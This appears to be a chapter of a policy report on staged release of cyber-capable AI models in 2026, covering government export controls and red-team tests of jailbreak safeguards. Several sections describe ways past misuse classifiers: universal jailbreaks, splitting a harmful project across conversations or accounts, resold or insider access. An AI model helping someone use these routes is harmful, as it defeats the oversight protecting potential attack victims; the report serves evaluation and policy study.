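A provider that can vet users, filter content and restrict later use still has to decide when to let more people in. Opening a model in stages gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses the model finds, and the provider time to improve its safeguards before more people gain access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages mainly to study possible misuse. In cybersecurity, the delay has a more concrete use, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever models attackers later obtain.

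A stage of restricted access helps defenders only if repairs reach users before similar models reach people who face no restrictions.

### How much time a stage buys

To repair a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, and write and test a patch. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, now that models can find so many. By early June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, about 1,000 a week. The announcement gives no figure for repairs, so it doesn't show how much safer the partners' software had become.

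In an invented example, software makers repair 300 of those 10,000 flaws a week, four out of five affected machines install each patch, and every flaw affects the same number of machines. If attackers get a similar model after six months, they will find about 38% of the original openings still there, because 2,200 flaws have no patch and a fifth of machines lack the other patches. After 12 months, every flaw has a patch and 20% of the openings remain. Doubling the repair rate to 600 a week would reduce the openings to 20% within six months. Finding another 10,000 flaws would not close any openings until someone had time to repair them.

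Patches can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In the ExploitBench tests described earlier, Mythos 5 had the patch for each flaw and built a complete exploit for more than half of the flaws. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter may therefore be in more danger just after a patch comes out than before.

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies depend on. In April, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, and in August it added a $35 million fund for patching and for automating parts of the work. The new fund provides credits for using Claude, which are most useful to maintainers with time to check what the model writes.

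Anthropic said in June that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. At least one competitor seems to have reached that level well before then. Axios had reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. In late June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cited a source who said the government had intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. That was about three weeks after Anthropic's forecast and 11 weeks after Project Glasswing began.

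These comparisons are rough. In June, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). On tests of multi-stage cyber operations, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. If the scores were comparable, OpenAI would have been about one release behind in November, but each company's scores come from its own set of tasks.

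OpenAI also put safeguards on GPT-5.6, so its release didn't give attackers an unrestricted equivalent of Mythos. Downloadable models are a more direct test of the forecast. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* describes a wave of Chinese open-weight systems, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 (released in July), that rival top American models. That comparison is about general ability and doesn't establish that any of them could hack as well as Mythos. Still, a software maker that counted on the full 12 months would have been taking a large risk. By late August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* was warning that attacks using AI would become far more widespread within months.

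### The two release sequences

The table follows both companies through 2026.

| Date | Company | Step | Who gained access | Evidence or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted security workers | Identity checks |
| April 7 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organizations | Thousands of serious flaws found; safeguards not ready for the public |
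| Spring | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber, then GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders | Closer vetting for models that refuse less |
| June 2 | Anthropic | Glasswing expansion | About 150 more organizations | Over 10,000 serious flaws found; importance of the new members' software |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable); selected partners (Mythos) | New classifiers, tested inside and outside the company |
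| June 12 | Anthropic | Both models withdrawn | Nobody | Government export order |
| June 26 | Anthropic | Mythos 5 restored | Listed US organizations | Commerce Department accepted the safeguards |
| June 26 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 preview | About 20 approved customers | Government request; uncertainty about risks |
| July 1 | Anthropic | Fable 5 restored | The public | Retrained classifier and government tests |
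| July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 general release | The public | Further government tests |
| August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red members | Separate approval for offensive work |
| August 21 | Anthropic | Mythos 5 inside Claude Security | Enterprise customers | Users receive only findings and suggested patches |
| October 6 | Anthropic | Three-tier Cyber Verification Program | Approved applicants | Stricter checks for riskier work |
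| November 5 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Some Daybreak Red members | Additional identity and account checks |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public (Fable); vetted organizations (Mythos) | Safeguards described as equally robust, with fewer blocks |

The evidence for the April step was strong. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers, who have patched them. The examples show that defenders needed the model and that releasing it to everyone at the time would have been reckless.

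For the June expansion, Anthropic chose organizations whose software many others depend on, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to choose these organizations, but the number of flaws found is a weaker reason to expand. If patching was already the slowest step, 150 new members would give the same maintainers more flaws to fix unless the members also did some of the repairs.

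Anthropic wrote on June 2 that no AI developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for general access to Mythos-level hacking abilities. A week later it released Fable. The release can be reconciled with that statement because Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and it gave up much of the precision in Fable's classifiers to keep the hacking abilities from public users.

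After June, the companies justified widening access further mostly by citing better safeguards or stricter checks on users. Those are sensible reasons to let more people in, but they don't show whether an earlier stage gave defenders enough time. The risk from new users could be low even if most of the flaws from the previous stage were still unfixed.

### The executive order on early access

On June 2, the day Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government see their strongest models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

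Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners might then have the model for months before the public does, although news reports have often described the 30 days as the time before public release.

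The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, where agencies and companies would confirm flaws and coordinate patches. This part of the order deals most directly with the repair bottleneck. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late.

The wording followed months of argument between administration officials worried about national security and others who opposed regulation. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days of government access. It also notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies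 in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already in such a conflict over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Anthropic and the administration had also been arguing about the Glasswing list. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The administration approved the 111 organizations Anthropic submitted, many of them abroad, but the company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, but the longer list damaged officials' trust. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

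Anthropic released Fable on June 9, and says the government had explicitly approved the release. Amazon's researchers then found a way around the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

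Accounts of June 12 differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with Anthropic said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a national security threat. At about 1 p.m. the company got 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

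The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models anywhere or letting any foreign national use them. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited laws about technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use. In The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters read the same letter as expressing a specific fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

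The order by its terms left Americans free to use Fable, but it also covered foreign nationals inside the US, such as a French student in Boston or Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, and often it didn't deal with them directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for internal tools and automated workflows that sent requests to the models. An American bank's tool could have passed on a foreign employee's question without anyone intending to break the order. Facing possible criminal penalties, Anthropic cut off access for all users.

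### The government's reasons

Officials had some reason to be alarmed. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for the public, and the safeguards were the only important difference between Mythos 5 and Fable. A credible report from one of Anthropic's largest investors that someone had got past those safeguards deserved urgent attention. Officials couldn't know within a day whether the same method would unlock something much worse.

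They were also unhappy with Anthropic's response. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that the company's initial position was that the problem wasn't real and it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official believed the company's reaction had led to the order.

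An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level. Any model at or above that level, the official said, would have to go through the administration, which would first make sure that the government's own systems were well enough defended. Anthropic had used the same argument for Glasswing, that delaying wider access gives defenders time to prepare, but here the government would decide when to end the delay.

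### What security experts objected to

Stamos organized an open letter against the order. More than 40 people had signed it by June 14 and nearly 150 by June 16, including people from Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and Sophos. The signers argued that the order took the best models away from defenders, while attackers could do the same things with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

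Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that defenders normally ask. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known. The company's later tests supported the experts on a narrow point, showing that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report.

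The two sides disagreed partly because officials looked at everything Mythos could do if its safeguards failed, while the experts looked at what this bypass had produced. A small bypass is worrying if it suggests that larger ones exist. Anthropic replied that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. This testing makes a larger failure less likely but, as Anthropic acknowledged, can't rule one out.

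The letter also said that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. That claim supports the case against the order, but it also undermines Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos so tightly. Stamos himself drew a more persuasive distinction, saying that Fable could demonstrate individual flaws, as other public models could, while Mythos could assemble complete attacks.

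A ban on foreign nationals was a poor match for the problem. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. The order had a practical effect because it made the whole service impossible to run legally.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and one export control expert told Reuters the department had never used that power before. Other experts said the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how people use Claude. The weights stay on American computers and only the outputs go abroad. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might conflict with free speech protections. Anthropic complied instead of challenging the letter in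 court, so the question remains open.

Critics were as worried about future models as about this one. Stamos told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Companies might respond by removing abilities that defenders already rely on. Moussouris said any fix that stopped the behavior would make the model less useful to defenders.

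### The retrained classifier and the end of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14 and met Commerce officials the next day. The talks stalled, partly because officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no known technique prevents this.

The eventual settlement required much less and centered on the retrained classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also caused more false blocks in everyday coding, which confirmed Moussouris's warning about the downsides.

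Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers thought highly of safeguards that the department's order had treated as inadequate.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The permission covered the listed organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so neither those organizations nor Anthropic had to keep separating staff by nationality (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

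At the same time, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

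By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first of these. An agreed scale might have let officials ask for a new classifier without taking the model offline. But the scale wouldn't have settled whose assessment to believe on the first day, when the government had Amazon's warning and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

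Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before it came out. Axios described this as the US government's first such request to an American AI company. On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 unnamed customers that the administration had approved.

OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company accepted that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks. But it objected to making government selection the normal way to release models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

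CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. In July the company released GPT-5.6 to the public. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The executive order says the same. But two weeks before the preview, a company had declined a government request and received an export order the same day. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but had good reason to think it could lose the model if it did.

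CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on July 17 that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. The White House again denied that it approved releases. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) presented the change as a transfer of power from AI companies to the government.

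That transfer would partly answer the objection that private companies shouldn't choose who gets the best defensive tools. An elected government is accountable for public safety, and its intelligence agencies may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out. But the government's process has been even less visible than the companies'. The deadline for the voluntary framework passed on August 1 without a public announcement. Officials met the main developers three days later, and the resulting framework may stay private. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in the "trusted partner" program as among the most sought-after in corporate America, although outsiders were confused about how it worked. A rejected hospital network can't correct its application if it doesn't know the criteria, and nobody outside can check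 whether officials favor their allies.

The Specialized Access tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is easier to examine because Anthropic publishes the main requirements, so a company knows what to prepare. The government helps review applicants for this tier too, but its role in each decision is still unclear.

The August framework covers only closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and not models that anyone can download. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of adoption. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, replied that the country still had no predictable process set out in law, and that a voluntary process for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before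 release*.

The exemption also weakens any plan to give defenders more time. Testing downloadable models could show American defenders how close the newest ones are to the restricted models, and so how long they have left to patch, though it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both kinds of model. During the June dispute, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

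### Access in Europe

The June order cut off European users along with everyone else. Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1, but the government initially approved Mythos 5 only for US organizations, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other Glasswing partners. European partners therefore waited longer for the stronger model, even though they run some of the same software as the US organizations. An unrepaired flaw at a European supplier can also expose its American customers.

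In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organizations. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

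Securing one's own systems first follows from staging access, but here it hurt safety. In June, Anthropic had cited outside testers, including the British institute, as evidence that Fable's safeguards worked. Anthropic went ahead with Mythos 5.1 without the institute's help.

The European Union treats staged access as one safety measure among several and leaves the choice of users to the developer. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. For models that could pose severe, large-scale risks, the code suggests limiting access to vetted users, widening it gradually based on monitoring after release, or withholding the weights at first. Developers must report their safety measures to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the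 act's rules on such models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code advises developers to widen access on the basis of monitoring. A developer that followed this advice closely would have to show what it had learned from one group of users before admitting the next, and a new round of vetting wouldn't be enough. But these rules apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, so they don't entitle a European hospital to a model that Anthropic or the US government restricts to the United States.

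### The November pause

On November 30, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

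The pause makes the next public stage depend on the quality of the safeguards instead of a date. It applies to general release, so Anthropic can keep giving new models to vetted organizations. Defenders in the verification programs could gain a longer head start over the public, including attackers who rely on public models. Defenders who can't qualify would have to keep using Fable 5.2 or turn to a competitor.

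The pause doesn't bind those competitors. If OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, attackers won't need Anthropic's. "Improve" could mean catching more misuse, blocking fewer harmless requests, or both. Anthropic could quickly meet a demand for more blocking by lowering its filters' thresholds, as it did in effect with Fable's wide safety margin in June, but that would also block more work by the security engineers who most need the new model. Since Anthropic imposed the pause on itself, it will also decide when the filters are good enough to end it.

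## How well the controls have held up in tests and in practice

Anthropic's pause on new public models is due to end when its misuse filters improve, and the most direct way to check this is to have skilled people attack the filters. Failed attacks can't prove that a safeguard is unbreakable, so testers measure how much time, skill and persistence a successful attack takes. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it expected the cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it didn't expect them to be perfect.

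Results also depend on what counts as success. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one forbidden task, and the attacker has to start again for the next one. A universal jailbreak works on most or all forbidden tasks, so it can do harm on a much larger scale. Getting one forbidden answer is also easier than using the model for an attack with dozens of steps, because the safeguards can catch the attack at any step.

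### The tests of Fable 5

For most of its tests, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks, such as creating ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so if a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, chose its own tests.

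| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers, then parts of longer tasks |
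| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |

In the public bounty, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan paid people for successful jailbreaks. Attempts averaged about 36 seconds, so many must have been quick. Both successes were on simpler tasks that also have defensive uses. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, so the contest provides little evidence of how well the controls would hold up against attackers who can.

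The public contest took place before Fable's release and used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in. The two models have separate probes, which may not perform equally well. A stronger model might also need less guidance from an attacker, which would give the classifiers fewer suspicious messages to catch.

The private bounty avoided this problem by using Fable itself. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, 2,000 failures would put that chance below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. But attackers differ in skill, and an expert who works for a month may succeed even though 2,000 submissions failed. Anthropic also verified participants' identities and ran the contest only briefly, which limited the number of submissions. It then began paying testers by the hour, partly because the contest was so hard that they might have lost interest.

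The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. Unlike bounty participants, it could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. This is the clearest evidence that Fable's safeguards were much stronger than earlier ones. However, the tasks were short, and Anthropic had built the attacker to help improve the classifiers, so the classifiers may do better against it than against an unfamiliar attacker.

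AISI tested the launch version of Fable's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of malicious work, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still trying when Fable launched. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because it had little time to test and first had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

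The bounty counted only completed tasks, so its results may understate what the public achieved in 100,000 attempts compared with AISI's few government testers. AISI did not reliably complete long tasks either. Together, the tests suggest that experts could get some forbidden answers from Fable fairly quickly, but that a complete attack was much harder.

Tests with known jailbreaks were a poor guide to what experts could do. Another outside partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable and got no help with any harmful single request. Developers can train classifiers on published jailbreaks, but AISI's testers could develop new ones.

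Public claims of jailbreaks began soon after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The Amazon report that led to the export order set off a similar dispute days later.

### Results for later models

In September, Anthropic reran its automated test with a revised set of tasks and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The testing company 10a Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used its own automated attacker to request information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects, and got useful answers to only two questions, both on dual-use subjects.

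Help Net Security reports that AISI and two other organizations tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its release. Testing the underlying model can show how it behaves, but not whether the classifiers around it are as robust as Anthropic says.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did worse in an earlier AISI test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. Developing the jailbreak took about six hours, according to Digital Today.

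OpenAI has since strengthened both the classifiers and the models' own refusals. In its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in one of these tests specifically to get past earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. To check whether Astra could also refuse attacks it hadn't been trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to produce training data.

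A refusal rate of 91.5% wouldn't be enough on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also tests the model against a series of attacks, and counts the whole series as a failure if any one attack succeeds. Astra improved on earlier models in this test as well. The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that protect the public version, which a real attacker would also have to get past.

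A successful jailbreak would also give an attacker a more capable model than it would have a few months ago. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network, Zero Energy, whose designers had not planted any way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. When models improve this fast, safeguards have to get harder to break to keep the overall risk from rising.

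### Harmless pieces that add up

A classifier could classify every output correctly and still miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking parts, such as a break-in planned over several conversations. A system that checks each answer separately has to either allow every part or block many harmless people who want only one.

Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 by acting as an attacker. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, it never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks of the model's controls, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted work. The other ten used requests that Anthropic's rules allow individually. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the remaining four each led to one only with the help of a second, less capable model.

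Anthropic pointed out that these successes took a lot of manual work and applied only to particular tasks. It expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. Giving those models the same tasks without any material from Fable would test this. Even if Anthropic is right about these tasks, the same approach could matter more on harder ones, where Fable might contribute something no weaker model could produce.

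Safeguards that check a whole conversation can assess together the parts of a task that a user has split across several requests. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past Fable 5's safeguards and found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared, not only to risky words. The model itself can also respond to the overall pattern. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked Mythos 5 for the parts of a fake-account propaganda campaign one at a time. The model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already put together, but the user still had the earlier answers.

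An attacker can avoid a check on one conversation by starting another, so providers also look at an account's activity over time. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 monitor patterns across requests. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI gives its monitoring systems more context and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use work. This stricter treatment affects fewer users than a lower threshold for everyone would. Mistakes are again most likely to affect security workers.

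Account checks can't connect work that an attacker splits among several accounts unless the provider finds a link between them. Providers look for such links to catch distillation. Help Net Security cites an Anthropic figure that the protections used in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. But distillers need enormous numbers of answers, so their accounts are easier to notice than those of someone planning a break-in, who might need only three accounts and a few dozen questions.

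No provider can see the requests its users send to a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare warnings about suspicious users, but each would have to share information about its customers, and neither would recognize a project that looked harmless on both services. If an attacker runs a downloaded model for part of the work, there may be no provider that can see that part.

### Access in the wrong hands

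The first serious failure of restricted access involved people who had never applied for it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a small group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's computer environment on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model. An employee of the contractor appears to have helped, and the group used the model regularly from then on. Bloomberg revealed the access on April 21, after members of the group showed it screenshots and a live demonstration.

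For two weeks, outsiders could use a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities, and whatever monitoring was in place did not shut them out. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity, which was lucky. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

Careful vetting of the Project Glasswing partners couldn't have prevented the breach, because it didn't come through a partner. Every company with access to a model, including companies that work for the provider, adds employees, devices and passwords that someone could misuse. The person who apparently helped from inside could probably have passed an identity check.

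Anthropic's later rules for the Cyber Verification Program, such as background checks and controlled devices, address similar weaknesses among its customers. The 30-day storage rule also makes intrusions easier to investigate. But because these rules apply to customers, they would not prevent another breach like the one in April, which came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

In November, CyberScoop covered a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models. Resale defeats vetting because the account may belong to a real person who passed every check, while someone else writes the prompts.

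The danger of a resold account depends on its type. The buyer of an ordinary Fable account still faces the public classifiers, and mainly gains anonymity and a quick replacement after a ban. A resold Red Team account would also come with loosened safeguards, so it would be far more useful to an attacker.

OpenAI's ban on reselling Daybreak access does little until the company catches the seller. Its hardware keys and approved network addresses are harder to get around, because a buyer can't log in with only a password. But a dishonest member can still sit at an approved computer and type in a buyer's requests.

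Account monitoring might catch such a member, because several buyers would probably bring unrelated projects. However, a consultancy with several clients produces the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the provider would need to know who the consultancy's clients are, which is one practical reason for Anthropic to approve managed services separately.

### When another model will do

Controls on one model achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's and a Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities as those in the Amazon report, so blocking Fable's answers would have inconvenienced an attacker only slightly.

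Restrictions matter more for tasks that only the best models can do, but other models soon catch up. In Anthropic's June results on ExploitBench, the test of building browser exploits, GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 points out of 16 and Mythos 5 averaged 10.75. On September 1, OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI suspected that information about the test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. On that test, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. The companies ran their tests under different conditions, but OpenAI had clearly closed a large gap in less than three months.

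Models can gain hacking ability without their developers aiming for it. According to Digital Today, AISI thinks that if better general reasoning and autonomy are producing these gains, similar gains could soon appear in many models.

Attackers can choose among all the models capable of a task, so a rival model helps them only if its safeguards are easier to get past. Astra also has strong safeguards, so its existence doesn't make Fable's pointless. If one provider's safeguards take a week to break and another's take six hours, the delay for a task both models can do is six hours. Once a downloadable model can do the same task, anyone able to run it faces no delay.

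These controls delay misuse but don't prevent it permanently. They give defenders time to make repairs, and they can keep a dangerous ability from people who lack the skill to run a downloaded model. The delay is most useful for the few tasks that only closed models can do, and a provider can't know how long that will remain true.

### A shared scale of severity

The arguments over Fable showed that "jailbreak" can mean anything from a minor annoyance to a possible emergency. Software security has long had a common scoring system for vulnerabilities. Anthropic began work on an equivalent for AI in June and published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

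Reviewers score capability gain first. If the jailbreak adds nothing to the tools attackers already have, they rate it CJS-0 and stop scoring. Otherwise the level depends on the sum of the scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and discoverability. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It would have been serious if a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak, producing the same answer, would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

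By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique might also have been CJS-0. The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score high for breadth but lower for discoverability, as long as the testers kept it secret. A leak could quickly raise its level, so a rating needs a date and someone to update it.

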